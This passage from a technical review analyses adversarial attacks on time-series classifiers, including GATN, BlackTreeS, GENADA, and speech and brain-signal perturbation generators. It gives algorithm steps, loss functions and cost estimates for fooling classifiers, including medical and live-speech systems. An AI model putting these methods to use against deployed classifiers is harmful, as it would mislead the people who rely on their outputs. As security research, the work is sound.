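On Cricket, the student is a more likely cause of the failure. The attack on FCN found 15 adversarial examples using the network's own gradients, but only one using a student's. The student had to learn to copy the target from half of the test set, which contains 36 series, or three per class. If its kernels slide along the time axis and each pooling layer halves the length, its first fully connected layer alone has 568,320 weights. Across the 18 multivariate datasets, the white-box attack on FCN found 12 times as many adversarial examples as the black-box attack, compared with three times as many on the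 42 univariate datasets. This difference may be partly because students had too few series to learn from.

Neither paper reports how many of the changed series fool the student, or how often the student and the target agree on them. Both measurements would help show why the attack failed. If the changed series fool the student in, say, 45 of 50 cases but never fool the target, the GATN has learned to fool the student, but its perturbations don't transfer. If they don't fool the student either, the problem lies in how the GATN was trained.

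The search over $\beta$ tried only five values, so it may have missed a good setting. If the penalty limited the GATN, the changes to the series should be small. On Trace, the typical change was about 0.3, which is not small. In both attacks on 1-NN DTW for Cricket, it was only 0.11, among the smallest in the study, and the GATN might have found more adversarial examples with a weaker penalty.

The count could also be low because a reranking parameter of 1.5 gives the target class only a narrow lead, which a slight disagreement between the student and target models can eliminate.

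On AtrialFibrillation, the attacker may have had too few series to work with. The test set has 15, and only those the classifier labelled correctly count. If 1-NN DTW labelled about half of them correctly, and a third of those were already in the target class, five remained. This explanation doesn't work for FCN, which must have labelled at least 13 of the 15 series correctly because 13 adversarial examples were found with target class 1. Several of those 13 series were presumably outside class 0, yet the white-box attack targeting class 0 changed only one label.

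### What zero successes in 50 attempts imply

Suppose an attack succeeds on each series with probability $p$, independently of the others. The probability that it fails on all $n$ series is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the 95 per cent upper bound on the success rate:

$$p_{\text{max}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For 50 series, the bound is 5.8 per cent. If the true rate were exactly that, one in 20 tests of 50 series would still find no adversarial example. For Trace, counting only the 37 or so series outside the target class is fairer, assuming the classifier labelled them all correctly. The table also covers Cricket and AtrialFibrillation, for which the number of series tested is unclear.

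| Zero result | Series, $n$ | Upper bound on the success rate (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Trace, half of the test set | 50 | 5.8 |
| Trace, without the target class | 37 | 7.8 |
| Cricket, half of the test set | 36 | 8.0 |
| Cricket, full test set | 72 | 4.1 |
| AtrialFibrillation, half of the test set | 7 | 34.8 |
| AtrialFibrillation, full test set | 15 | 18.1 |

The assumption of independence is doubtful because all 50 Trace series went through the same GATN, which was trained once against one student. If that training went badly, the attack would fail on all of them. The bound therefore applies only to this trained GATN on more series of the same kind. Estimating how often the method fails would require training several GATNs from different starting weights, because the 50 series count as a single observation for that purpose.

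Nor does the bound limit the success of a stronger attack. Let $a$ be the share of series that have an adversarial example within a given limit, and $q$ the share of those for which the attack finds one. The success rate is

$$p = a\,q.$$

Zero successes in 37 attempts suggest that the attack succeeds on at most 7.8 per cent of series. This rate is the share of series that are vulnerable multiplied by the attack's success rate on those series. A rate of 7.8 per cent could therefore mean that 7.8 per cent of the series are vulnerable and the attack always succeeds on them, or that all the series are vulnerable and it succeeds on only 7.8 per cent.

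Trace itself is a counterexample. When Karim and colleagues switched to target class 2, the black-box attack fooled 1-NN DTW on 9 of the 50 series (18 per cent), well above both bounds. The white-box attack on FCN had succeeded only once before the switch, for which the corresponding upper bound is 9.1 per cent, but its success rate afterwards was 74 per cent.

Improving the generator can also raise the count. In *Generating Adversarial Samples on Multivariate Time Series using Variational Autoencoders*, Harford, Karim and Darabi replaced the GATN's generator with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a series into a short random code and rebuilds the series from that code. They reported a larger fraction of successful attacks in tests on 30 multivariate datasets.

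The choice of norm can matter just as much. *Towards an Awareness of Time Series Anomaly Detection Models' Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022) describes attacks on MSCRED, a network that detects unusual stretches in sensor data. A version of FGSM that limits the sum of the absolute changes barely affected its results. The usual version, which limits the change to each value, made it flag everything as an anomaly. Someone who had tried only the first version might have called the detector robust.

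### BlackTreeS

An attacker can query the classifier instead of using a student. *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Time Series Classification* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes one such attack, BlackTreeS. It needs the classifier's output for any series the attacker submits, including a score that responds to small changes in the series, but no gradients or training data.

The attacker can estimate a gradient by raising one value slightly and recording the change in the score:

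$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{tm}} \approx \frac{r(X + \eta\, e_{tm}) - r(X)}{\eta}.$$

Here $r$ is the score, $\eta$ is a small number and $e_{tm}$ is 1 at time step $t$ of channel $m$ and 0 elsewhere. In UWave, a gesture dataset with 315 time steps and three channels, each estimate of the full gradient would take 945 such queries. BlackTreeS saves queries by first searching for the time steps that matter most:

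1. Divide the series into four stretches.
2. Raise all the values in one stretch by $\eta$ and record the change in the score. Repeat this for each stretch.
3. Keep the 20 stretches with the largest effect (or all of them, if there are fewer), divide each into four and test again. Continue down to single time steps.
4. Estimate the gradient for each channel at the 20 selected time steps, and change only those values.
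5. If the classifier doesn't yet output the chosen label, repeat the search on the changed series. Stop after changing 100 time steps.

On UWave, one round takes about 200 queries for the search and 60 for the gradients. The number of queries saved grows with the length of the series. On Cricket, one round would take about 400 queries instead of 7,182.

The search can miss important time steps when their effects cancel. The small convolution in the first section had the gradient (−0.5, 0, 0.5, 0). Raising all four values together leaves its output unchanged, so a search that tested the whole series at once would miss the effects of the first and third values. Testing each half separately reveals both. Ding and colleagues measured how accurately the method picks out the 50 time steps with the largest gradients in UWave. The stretch test was right 81 to 88 per cent of the time, compared with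 92 to 96 per cent for testing each value separately.

They attacked five neural networks on 88 test series from UWave. Two of the networks were recurrent, two were convolutional, and the fifth was DynamicConv, which they class as a self-attention network, meaning one that weighs each time step against the others. The attacks were targeted, with a limit of 0.3 on each change. The table compares BlackTreeS with an attack through a substitute network, equivalent to Karim and colleagues' student, and with projected gradient descent (PGD), a white-box attack closely related to BIM. Figures are success rates in per cent.

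| Classifier | Substitute network | PGD, white-box | BlackTreeS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional recurrent network | 2.3 | 22.7 | 26.1 |
| LSTM | 6.8 | 21.6 | 27.3 |
| Convolutional network | 33.0 | 58.0 | 100.0 |
| Temporal convolutional network | 5.7 | 47.7 | 60.2 |
| DynamicConv | 6.8 | 58.0 | 73.9 |
| Mean | 10.9 | 41.6 | 57.5 |

BlackTreeS had a mean success rate of 70.3 per cent on Climate, a weather dataset, and 93.8 per cent on Eye, a two-class dataset. When Ding and colleagues chose time steps at random instead of searching for them, the rates fell to 27.5 per cent on UWave, 50.3 on Climate and 82.3 on Eye. The search doubled the success rate on UWave but made little difference on Eye, where changing almost any time steps was enough.

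BlackTreeS did better than PGD, which is surprising because PGD uses exact gradients and can change every time step. PGD may have run with poor settings, or BlackTreeS may have made larger changes. In the printed BlackTreeS algorithm, the limit of 0.3 applies to each estimated gradient and not to the total change, so repeated steps could exceed it. In one comparison from *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026), PGD succeeded on 84.6 per cent of series in the LowVar dataset and BlackTreeS on 74.0 per cent. On SeqComb-UV, the rates were 50.2 and 51.8 per cent, a difference within the margin of error.

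Recurrent networks were the hardest to attack. Ding and colleagues blame the networks' many nonlinear operations, which they say spoil gradient estimates made by changing all the values at once. In their example, the function $x_1 x_2$ has gradient (1, 3) at the point (3, 1), but a test that raises $x_1$ and lowers $x_2$ gives an estimate of (−2, 2), with the wrong sign for $x_1$. The linear function $x_1 + 3x_2$ gives the same wrong estimate, so the example doesn't show that nonlinearity is to blame. Using too few test directions would cause the same error. PGD, which needs no gradient estimates, also succeeded on less than a quarter of the series when attacking the recurrent networks.

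### A weak student or a robust classifier

The results for UWave show how misleading an attack through a student can be. Against the bidirectional recurrent network, the substitute attack succeeded on 2.3 per cent of the series, or 2 of 88. If Ding and colleagues had tested only 37 series, as many as were effectively under attack in Trace, the probability of no success at all would have been

$$(1 - 0.023)^{37} \approx 0.43.$$

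BlackTreeS would have been expected to fool the network on about ten of the same 37 series, or roughly a quarter. The zero would have come from the substitute model and would not have shown that the network was robust on those ten series.

A second, direct attack can therefore test the results on Trace and Cricket, where no adversarial example was found. It should use the same trained classifier, series, perturbation limit and definition of success. If the direct attack succeeds where the student's perturbations fail, the classifier was vulnerable and the failure came from the student or the GATN trained on it. The temporal convolutional network on UWave fits this pattern, since attacks succeeded 5.7 per cent of the time through the substitute and 60.2 per cent with direct queries.

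If the direct attack also fails, a poor student model alone doesn't explain the failure. The classifier is then more likely to be robust, but both attacks may still share a weakness, such as unhelpful gradients. The recurrent networks on UWave are an intermediate case, because all the attacks did badly on them but the best still succeeded on more than a quarter of the series.

Ding and colleagues didn't test 1-NN DTW or any of the three datasets on which no adversarial example was found. BlackTreeS could attack 1-NN DTW if the attacker received the class probabilities that Karim and colleagues computed from the distances. It wouldn't work if the attacker received only labels, because their gradient is zero almost everywhere.

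Other attacks can work with predicted labels alone. *Universal Distributional Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attack with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduces DBAR and tests it against a ResNet on ten UCR datasets. An attack counted as successful if it changed the label with a perturbation smaller than 0.1. DBAR had a higher success rate than FGSM and BIM on six datasets, tied on one and did worse on three, even though both use the network's gradients. Running DBAR on 1-NN DTW would test the black-box results on Trace and Cricket, where no adversarial example was found, without using a student model or giving the attacker extra information.

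### Finding none and proving that none exists

A single adversarial example proves that a classifier is vulnerable on a particular series, but no number of failed attacks can prove that it is robust there, because they test only some of the permitted perturbations. A Trace series has 275 values. Even if an attacker could only raise each value by 0.1, lower it by 0.1 or leave it unchanged, there would be 3²⁷⁵ possible perturbations, or about 10¹³¹, and real attacks can also change each value by any amount in between.

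A proof that no adversarial example exists has to cover every permitted perturbation. For a linear classifier, this takes one calculation. In the earlier example with 24 time steps, changes of up to 0.1 per step could move the score by at most 0.048. A series with a score of 0.5 would therefore keep its label under every permitted perturbation, including those nobody has tried. Such a proof is called a certificate and applies only to that series and that limit. Karim and colleagues found no adversarial examples for 1-NN DTW and FCN on Trace, but this result is not a certificate, even for the 50 series they attacked.

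## Later generator networks for speech and sensor data

Later generator networks for speech, brain signals and sensor data dropped the GATN's gradient input and returned to the ATN's simpler design, which needs no gradient after training. Their designers mainly promise speed, with attacks about as strong as iterative ones generated in a fraction of the time.

### A generator for speech

An attacker has about a second to disturb live speech. With this limit in mind, Xie, Li and colleagues (2020) attacked three sound classifiers in *Enabling Fast and Universal Audio Adversarial Attack Using Generative Model*. The first recognises ten spoken commands in one-second recordings of 16,000 values each, the second identifies 109 speakers, and the third sorts environmental sounds into ten classes. Their accuracies before the attack were 89.2, 92.8 and 83.4 per cent respectively.

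The generator is a Wave-U-Net, a convolutional network originally designed to separate the sources in a recording. Five blocks shorten the series and five lengthen it again. Baluja and Fischer needed a separate ATN for each target class, but Xie and colleagues gave each class an embedding, a set of trainable numbers, and inserted the target class's embedding at the network's narrowest point. For the 109 speakers, this cut the memory needed from 259 to 3.5 megabytes.

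Each training step works as follows:

1. Take 100 recordings and choose one target class $t$ at random.
2. Insert the embedding for $t$ and compute a perturbation $\delta$ for each recording $x$.
3. Limit every value of $\delta$ to the range from $-\tau$ to $\tau$, and add it to the recording.
4. Run the classifier on the result, then adjust the generator and the embedding to reduce the loss

$$-\log F_t(x+\delta) + \beta\,\|\delta\|_2 ,$$

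where $F_t$ is the probability of the target class and $\beta$ is 0.1. Like the ATN's loss, this one balances reaching the target against changing the input. But Xie and colleagues dropped the reranking function and added the hard limit $\tau$. For commands and speakers, they started with $\tau = 0.1$ and lowered it to 0.05 and then 0.03 during training, because this helped the training converge. At the final limit, the perturbation's peak was about 3 per cent of the recording's peak.

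The table shows the percentage of targeted attacks that succeeded, with the time per recording in brackets. C&W, named after Carlini and Wagner, is a slow attack that optimises a perturbation for each recording.

| Task | FGSM | PGD | C&W | Generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands | 11.9 (0.05 s) | 96.0 (1.36 s) | 97.9 (9.16 s) | 97.8 (0.05 s) |
| Speakers | 1.7 (0.05 s) | 97.5 (4.33 s) | 98.1 (10.74 s) | 98.4 (0.05 s) |
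| Environmental sounds | 14.5 (0.05 s) | 91.7 (1.85 s) | 92.6 (4.69 s) | 92.9 (0.05 s) |

The generator matched the two iterative attacks and took no longer than FGSM. The 214-fold speedup that Xie and colleagues highlight comes from the most favourable comparison, against C&W on speaker recognition. The generator was 27 times faster than PGD on command recognition.

FGSM achieved almost nothing here. A randomly chosen target is already the correct class for about one recording in ten, or one in 109 in the speaker task. If Xie and colleagues counted these recordings as successes, an attack that changed nothing would have scored about 10 per cent, or 1 per cent on the speaker task. PGD did hardly better when they limited it to 0.065 seconds, enough for roughly one iteration, scoring 12.0, 1.0 and 10.1 per cent on the three tasks. FGSM had done far more damage on the UCR datasets, but there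 any wrong label counted as a success.

The generator needs the whole recording before it can compute a perturbation, so it can't attack live speech, however fast it runs. Xie and colleagues therefore also made universal perturbations. They replaced the recording at the generator's input with a single trainable series $U$, kept the generator fixed, and adjusted $U$ until the output worked on as many recordings as possible. One perturbation per target class succeeded on 89.9, 89.6 and 86.1 per cent of recordings in the three tasks, a loss of only 7 to 9 points. In these tests the perturbation always started at the same time as the recording, but an attacker in a room with a live speaker would have to get the timing right.

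The universal attack was weaker against a classifier it had not been trained on. Xie and colleagues trained it on a substitute network and tested it on the real target, which mislabelled 73.5 per cent of commands, 80.5 per cent of speakers and 69.3 per cent of environmental sounds. These figures count any wrong label and include the 7 to 17 per cent of recordings that the classifiers got wrong without an attack.

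### A generator for brain signals

*Generative Perturbation Network for Universal Adversarial Attacks on Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2023) describes a similar generator for classifiers of electroencephalograms, which are recordings of scalp voltages. The basic network produces universal perturbations, either targeted or untargeted, and one extension can handle several target classes and several victim classifiers. These perturbations fooled classifiers more often than earlier universal ones and transferred better between networks. A second extension computes a separate perturbation for each signal. It performed about as well as earlier per-signal attacks and took much less time, consistent with the results on speech.

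### How GENADA works

GENADA, short for generative adversarial attack, appeared in August 2026 and applies the idea to univariate series from the UCR archive. Its generator $G$ outputs one number per time step. During training, the changed series is

$$x' = x + \epsilon \tanh\big(G(x)\big).$$

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, no value can change by more than $\epsilon$. Unlike the ATN, GENADA applies tanh only to the perturbation, so it does not restrict the range of the series. Training adjusts the generator's weights to push predictions towards the opposite label, while the classifier's weights stay fixed.

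For the attack, GENADA replaces tanh with the sign function. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.3 and the generator outputs 2, −0.1 and 0.5 at three time steps. The training formula changes the series by 0.29, −0.03 and 0.14, while the attack changes it by 0.3, −0.3 and 0.3. The second value moves ten times as far as in training, although the generator gave it little importance. Changing every time step by the full $\epsilon$ usually makes an attack stronger, but the classifier wasn't trained on these exact perturbations. Training can't use the sign function because its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so the generator would learn nothing.

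An iterative version applies the generator several times, each time to the output of the previous step. It resembles BIM, which the GENADA paper calls iFGSM, but uses the generator instead of the gradient. Training begins with three steps and adds one per epoch, usually up to 5 or 15. Only the last three steps pass gradients back to the generator, which keeps the computation manageable.

### Results on three datasets

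GENADA's developers tested it on three two-class datasets: PowerCons (household electricity use), GunPoint (hand movements) and Strawberry (food spectra). The targets were an LSTM, a convolutional network called ResCNN, and PatchTST, a transformer that splits a series into short patches and compares them with each other. The generators used the same three designs, plus a recurrent network called RNNA and a state-space model called S4. The budget was between 0.3 and 0.4, and iFGSM ran for ten iterations. The table gives fooling rates in per cent.

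| Dataset | Target | FGSM | iFGSM | GENADA | Iterative GENADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PowerCons | LSTM | 36.1 | 11.3 | 18.5 | 67.4 |
| PowerCons | PatchTST | 38.2 | 67.4 | 66.1 | 57.2 |
| PowerCons | ResCNN | 38.2 | 88.7 | 45.6 | 74.4 |
| GunPoint | LSTM | 53.3 | 82.0 | 71.3 | 77.3 |
| GunPoint | PatchTST | 87.6 | 96.9 | 77.3 | 90.7 |
| GunPoint | ResCNN | 6.4 | 98.9 | 87.3 | 77.3 |
| Strawberry | LSTM | 82.4 | 87.3 | 78.9 | 75.7 |
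| Strawberry | PatchTST | 62.9 | 89.3 | 95.1 | 90.0 |
| Strawberry | ResCNN | 22.7 | 96.9 | 97.3 | 53.0 |
| Mean | | 47.5 | 79.9 | 70.8 | 73.7 |

iFGSM beat the single-step GENADA in six of the nine cases and the iterative version in seven. One of GENADA's three wins, on Strawberry with ResCNN, is a difference of 0.4 points, or one or two of the 370 test series. The paper calls the attacks competitive with strong white-box methods, which is fair for Strawberry with PatchTST but not for PowerCons with ResCNN, where the single-step version reached about half of iFGSM's rate.

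The main exception is the LSTM on PowerCons. Iterative GENADA changed 67.4 per cent of its predictions, while iFGSM changed only 11.3 per cent, fewer than even FGSM. At least two thirds of the series therefore had a label-changing perturbation of 0.4 or less per step, and iFGSM missed most of them. This case also explains why iterative GENADA has a higher mean than the single-step version. Without it, the single-step version averages 77.4 per cent and the iterative version 74.5, so repeating the generator brought no consistent gain.

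The comparison favours GENADA in one respect, because the table gives each attack's best result over all generators and iFGSM has no generator to choose. Suppose five generators all had a true fooling rate of 75 per cent. On 150 test series, their measured rates would have a standard deviation of 3.5 points, and the best of five independent results would average about 79 per cent. The real generators also differed in quality. PatchTST was the most reliable, while the LSTM and ResCNN were consistently the weakest. An attacker could find the best design on separate validation series, but would have to train all five.

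The budget was also large, at three or four times the 0.1 that BIM had apparently needed to flip all of ResNet's predictions on Strawberry. With a budget that large, several attacks come close to 100 per cent success and the differences between them shrink. Since the sign function uses the whole budget at every step, GENADA's typical change is 0.3 to 0.4, about the same as the GATN's.

The results also don't show how GENADA would perform with more than two classes, a limitation its developers acknowledge. With ten classes, the generator would have to choose among nine wrong labels, and the easiest one may differ from series to series. The class embeddings of Xie and colleagues are one way to handle this, but nobody has reported combining them with GENADA.

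### The gradients in the training

GENADA's basic method needs the classifier's gradients in every training step. The GENADA paper still presents the method as suitable for black-box attacks, because the trained generator works without the classifier. Xiao and colleagues called AdvGAN "semi-whitebox" in this setting, and *GE-AdvGAN* (2024), which describes a later variant, keeps the term. It fits GENADA too, because an attacker needs a copy of the classifier to train the generator but not to use it later.

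As further support, the paper reports that GENADA still works when the generator and the target have different architectures. This doesn't test transfer, because a convolutional generator trained with an LSTM's gradients has learned to attack that LSTM. Showing transfer would require training the generator against one classifier and using it to attack another, as Xie and colleagues did with speech.

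Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Adversarial Attack Method for Multivariate Time Series Classification Based on AdvGAN*, also use a generator because white-box attacks depend on the target's parameters, training data and gradients. Once trained, the AdvGAN generator can attack without these, but its training still depends on them unless the attacker replaces the target with a student network.

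### Training a generator on stored attacks

GENADA's developers also tried distillation. They ran iFGSM once on every training series, stored the perturbations, and trained a generator to reproduce them. The loss for each series is

$$\|\delta^S - \delta^T\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\|\delta^S\|_2^2 ,$$

where $\delta^T$ is the stored perturbation from iFGSM, the teacher, and $\delta^S$ is the one from the generator, here called the student. (Unlike the student networks of Karim and colleagues, this one copies an attack and not a classifier.) The second term favours small perturbations. Once the teacher's perturbations are in store, training no longer involves the classifier at all.

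This saves computation but also removes useful information. An error of 0.1 adds the same amount to the student's loss at a time step that determines the label as at one that has no influence. If the teacher adds 0.3 at some step of one series and subtracts 0.3 at the same step of a very similar series, a student that can't distinguish the two gets the lowest loss by leaving that step unchanged.

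The distilled version keeps tanh during the attack because iFGSM's perturbations contain many values between the two extremes, which the sign function couldn't reproduce. However, the student may use a different budget in training than in the attack, which changes the size of its perturbations. Suppose the teacher changes a value by 0.15 within a budget of 0.3. A single-step student trained with a budget of 0.3 needs a tanh value of 0.5 to match this, and makes the same change in the attack. With a training budget of 0.2, it needs 0.75 and changes the value by 0.225 in the attack, 50% more than the teacher. With a training budget of 0.6, it changes the value by only 0.075, half as much as the teacher.

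A student can fool a classifier more often than its teacher does, because some of the student's errors help the attack. The paper's claim that a perfect student can match but not exceed its teacher's fooling rate holds only for an exact copy. On two of the three Strawberry targets, students using the S4 design beat iFGSM. *Cycle-Consistent Adversarial GAN* (2019) had reported a similar result for images, with a generator that learned from stored FGSM and BIM examples and fooled classifiers more often than either attack. Its training apparently also involved the target classifier, so the generator did not learn only by copying those attacks.

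Students did best on Strawberry, which has 613 training series. On GunPoint, which has 50, the best students kept most of the teacher's fooling rate, but those with weaker designs fell well behind. On PowerCons, the LSTM's teacher changed only 11.3 per cent of predictions, so even a student that copied it faithfully would be weak.

GENADA's developers suggest that distillation could make the method truly black-box if the teacher were a black-box attack, but they used iFGSM as the teacher. *Learn from Adversarial Examples* tests a similar idea on forecasting networks, which predict future values instead of a label. Its model learned from examples made with nVITA, a black-box attack that changes only a few values, and came close to nVITA's results with far fewer queries to the target.

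### What the convergence theorem assumes

The GENADA paper includes a theorem meant to show that the training works. Let $\ell_x(\delta)$ be the classifier's loss after adding $\delta$ to the series $x$, let $\delta_x^*$ be the most damaging perturbation within the budget, and let $G(x)$ now stand for the generator's finished perturbation. The theorem limits the average shortfall:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\ell_x(\delta_x^*) - \ell_x(G(x))\big] \;\le\; \frac{L}{2}\eta^2 + \frac{g^2}{2\mu}.$$

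It rests on three assumptions:

1. The loss is smooth: its gradient changes at a rate of at most $L$ as the perturbation changes.
2. For some choice of weights, the generator comes within a distance $\eta$ of the best perturbation for every series, however small $\eta$ is.
3. Training can't get stuck. If $J$ is the average loss the generator causes, the gap between $J$ and its highest possible value is at most $g^2/2\mu$, where $g$ is the size of the gradient of $J$ and $\mu$ is a positive constant.

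The second assumption is doubtful because the best perturbation can jump as the input changes. Suppose a series has a single value $x$ and the loss is $(x+\delta)^2$. With a budget of 0.3, the best perturbation is +0.3 for any positive $x$ and −0.3 for any negative one. A generator built from continuous functions can't jump, so close to zero its output must differ from one of these two values by at least 0.3. The third assumption covers the hardest part of the problem, since it rules out the mediocre solutions in which training might end. The paper's results suggest that training does end in such solutions, since different generator designs levelled off at different fooling rates.

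The printed proof also contains an error. It requires a lower bound on the loss that the generator causes but derives an upper bound. For example, suppose the loss equals $\delta$, so that its gradient is constant and $L$ is 0. With a budget of 0.3, the best perturbation is 0.3. A generator that outputs 0.2 misses it by $\eta = 0.1$ and falls short by 0.1 in loss, but the first term of the theorem is 0, which allows no shortfall. The correct term is $\|\nabla \ell_x(\delta_x^*)\|\,\eta + \frac{L}{2}\eta^2$, averaged over the series. Both versions of the term shrink to 0 as $\eta$ does, but a network of fixed size can't make $\eta$ arbitrarily small, so the corrected bound is looser.

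Even a flawless proof would guarantee nothing about any single series. The theorem concerns the average shortfall, and an average of 0.05 over 100 series could come from a shortfall of 5 on one series and none on the rest. It also concerns the loss rather than the label, so a generator with no shortfall still fails on a series if no perturbation within the budget changes its label. Finally, the average is taken over all possible series, while GunPoint's generator was trained on 50.

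### When a generator pays

A generator saves time on each attack but must first be trained. It breaks even after

$$N = \frac{C_{\text{train}}}{c_{\text{iter}} - c_{\text{gen}}}$$

attacks, where $C_{\text{train}}$ is the cost of training, $c_{\text{iter}}$ the cost of one iterative attack and $c_{\text{gen}}$ the cost of one attack by the generator.

Counting passes through the networks gives a rough estimate of $N$ for GENADA, assuming that the generator is as large as the classifier and that forward and backward passes take equal compute. iFGSM with ten iterations needs 20 passes per series, and single-step GENADA needs 1. Training needs a forward and a backward pass through both networks, or 4 passes per series and epoch. Distillation needs 20 passes per series for the teacher and then 2 per epoch. Most of GENADA's training runs levelled off after 10 to 100 epochs, and the maximum was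 200.

| Dataset | Training series | Test series | Break-even, 10 epochs | Break-even, 200 epochs | Break-even, distilled, 200 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GunPoint | 50 | 150 | 110 | 2,100 | 1,100 |
| PowerCons | 180 | 180 | 380 | 7,600 | 4,000 |
| Strawberry | 613 | 370 | 1,300 | 26,000 | 14,000 |

By this estimate, only GunPoint's generator could have saved computation overall on the test set, and only if 10 epochs were enough. Trying all five designs to find the best would take about five times as much training computation. Distillation roughly halves the computation at 200 epochs and saves more if the generator is much smaller than the classifier. The iterative version saves less per attack, since its 15 steps take 15 units, compared with 20 for iFGSM.

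Xie and colleagues trained their speech-command generator for 10,000 steps of 100 recordings each, or a million in all. If each recording took as long as one PGD iteration, about 0.065 seconds, training would take 18 hours. Each attack is 1.31 seconds faster than with PGD, so the time saved would equal the training time after about 50,000 recordings. Compared with C&W, it would take about 7,000. Processing many recordings in parallel would shorten training considerably, but it would also speed up PGD.

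Someone altering a few hundred stored medical records has little reason to train a generator, because iFGSM needs no training and was usually the stronger attack in the GENADA experiments. A generator makes more sense against a classifier that handles thousands of inputs and is rarely retrained, since retraining it may force the attacker to retrain the generator too.

Training a generator can be worthwhile for any number of attacks if they must meet a deadline. PGD needed 4.33 seconds to attack a 1.75-second speaker recording, which is too slow for live speech. A generator can also be worthwhile for an attacker who loses access to the classifier once the generator is trained, since iFGSM can't compute its gradients without the classifier.

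## Perturbations that a person can see

A success rate and a perturbation budget don't show whether a person would notice the change to a series. GENADA's generators moved every value by 0.3 to 0.4, and on a smooth curve even a change of 0.1 can stand out.

### A sawtooth on a smooth curve

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *ECGadv*, drew two lists of numbers as line plots and as strips of grey. The values lay between −1 and 1, and the lists differed by a few changes of 0.1. The difference was much easier to see in the line plots. With 256 shades of grey, a change of 0.1 is about 13 shades, which only slightly alters the brightness. On a plot 10 centimetres tall, it moves a point by 5 millimetres, and if the neighbouring points move the other way, the line bends sharply. *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations* (2025) compares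 a time series to a single row or column of pixels. A viewer sees a change to one row of a photograph among hundreds of other rows, but a time series has nothing around it to hide the change.

FGSM makes this worse because it often moves neighbouring values by the full budget in opposite directions. The table shows six consecutive values of an invented smooth curve before and after FGSM with a budget of 0.1.

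| Time step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Sign of the gradient | + | − | + | + | − | + |
| Value after FGSM | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Original change since last step | | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| New change since last step | | −0.14 | 0.25 | 0.04 | −0.17 | 0.22 |

The original curve rises steadily, by at most 0.06 per step. The perturbed curve falls twice and jumps by as much as 0.25. BIM also produces jumps like these, because its clipping leaves many points shifted by exactly +0.1 or −0.1.

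### An objective that penalises jumps

Pialla, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues (2022), in *Smooth perturbations for time series adversarial attacks*, designed an attack that avoids the sawtooth, the smooth gradient method (SGM). An extended version, *Time series adversarial attacks* (2023), adds a measure of smoothness and tests whether a network can detect the perturbations. SGM looks for the perturbation $r$ that minimises

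$$-\mu\, D_{KL}\big(f(x),\, f(x+r)\big) + \alpha\,\|r\|_2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{T-1} |r_i - r_{i+1}| .$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how far the classifier's probabilities have moved from their original values. If they start at 0.9 and 0.1, moving them to 0.6 and 0.4 gives a divergence of 0.23, and moving them to 0.2 and 0.8, which switches the label, gives 1.15. The second term penalises large perturbations. The third, known as a fused lasso, adds up the jumps between neighbouring values of the perturbation. Without this third term, the attack is the plain gradient method (GM).

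Pialla and colleagues set all three weights to 1. The perturbation in the table above has an L2 norm of 0.245 and its jumps add up to 0.8, so it would add 1.04 to the loss, almost cancelling the 1.15 reduction from switching the label. Raising all six values by 0.1 would add only 0.245, because it creates no jumps. On a series of 500 steps, the jumps in a perturbation that alternated between +0.1 and −0.1 would add up to about 100, so the attack has to use a smoother perturbation.

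SGM starts from a random perturbation and improves it by gradient descent. It can't start from zero, because the divergence is at its minimum there and its gradient is zero.

### Measures of smoothness

The fused lasso steers the attack. To compare the results, Pialla and colleagues use a different quantity, borrowed from the fitting of smooth curves in computer graphics. Apart from small corrections to the indices, it is

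$$s(x) = \frac{1}{T-2} \sum_{t=2}^{T-1} (x_{t-1} - 2x_t + x_{t+1})^2 .$$

Each bracket is the difference between two successive changes, so it is zero on a straight line and large at a sharp corner. A lower $s$ means a smoother series. Chen and colleagues use a third measure, the variance of the differences between neighbouring values of the perturbation.

The next table applies all three to the six-step curve, with four perturbations that never exceed 0.1.

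| Perturbation | L2 norm | Sum of jumps | Variance of differences | $s$ of the changed series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM's signs, as above | 0.245 | 0.8 | 0.032 | 0.098 |
| −0.1 three times, then +0.1 three times | 0.245 | 0.2 | 0.006 | 0.020 |
| Even rise from −0.1 to +0.1 | 0.167 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.0001 |
| +0.1 at every step | 0.245 | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 |

The original curve also has an $s$ of 0.0001, so FGSM made it almost a thousand times rougher. The L2 norm is the same for the sawtooth and the constant shift, although only the sawtooth would look odd. The sum of jumps is the same for one abrupt jump and an even rise, so SGM's penalty doesn't rule out a visible step. An even rise also has a variance of zero, although Chen and colleagues write that zero variance implies a constant perturbation. On a long recording, such a rise could become a large drift.

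Pialla and colleagues also claim to prove that the series with the lower $s$ always has the smaller limit on how sharply it can bend. This is false, because $s$ is an average. A series with one corner of size 1 has a lower $s$ than an equally long series with five corners of size 0.5, since 1² is less than 5 × 0.5², but a person may notice the one sharp corner first. The measure depends on the perturbation's size as well as its shape, so a very small sawtooth can score well.

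### SGM and BIM on 128 datasets

Pialla and colleagues attacked InceptionTime, a convolutional network that was among the most accurate time-series classifiers in 2019. They trained it on all 128 UCR datasets and attacked the test series. BIM ran for 1,000 iterations with a budget of 0.1. The success rates are fooling rates.

Pialla and colleagues compare the attacks in plots with one dot per dataset and give no mean success rates. SGM did better than BIM on about half the datasets and worse on the other half, and BIM's perturbations had the larger L2 norm on most. GM, which has no smoothness term, beat SGM on almost every dataset. When they raised $\lambda$ on the datasets Beef and Car, SGM changed fewer predictions. Smoothing therefore made the attack less successful, especially where the classes were very distinct or the series themselves were smooth.

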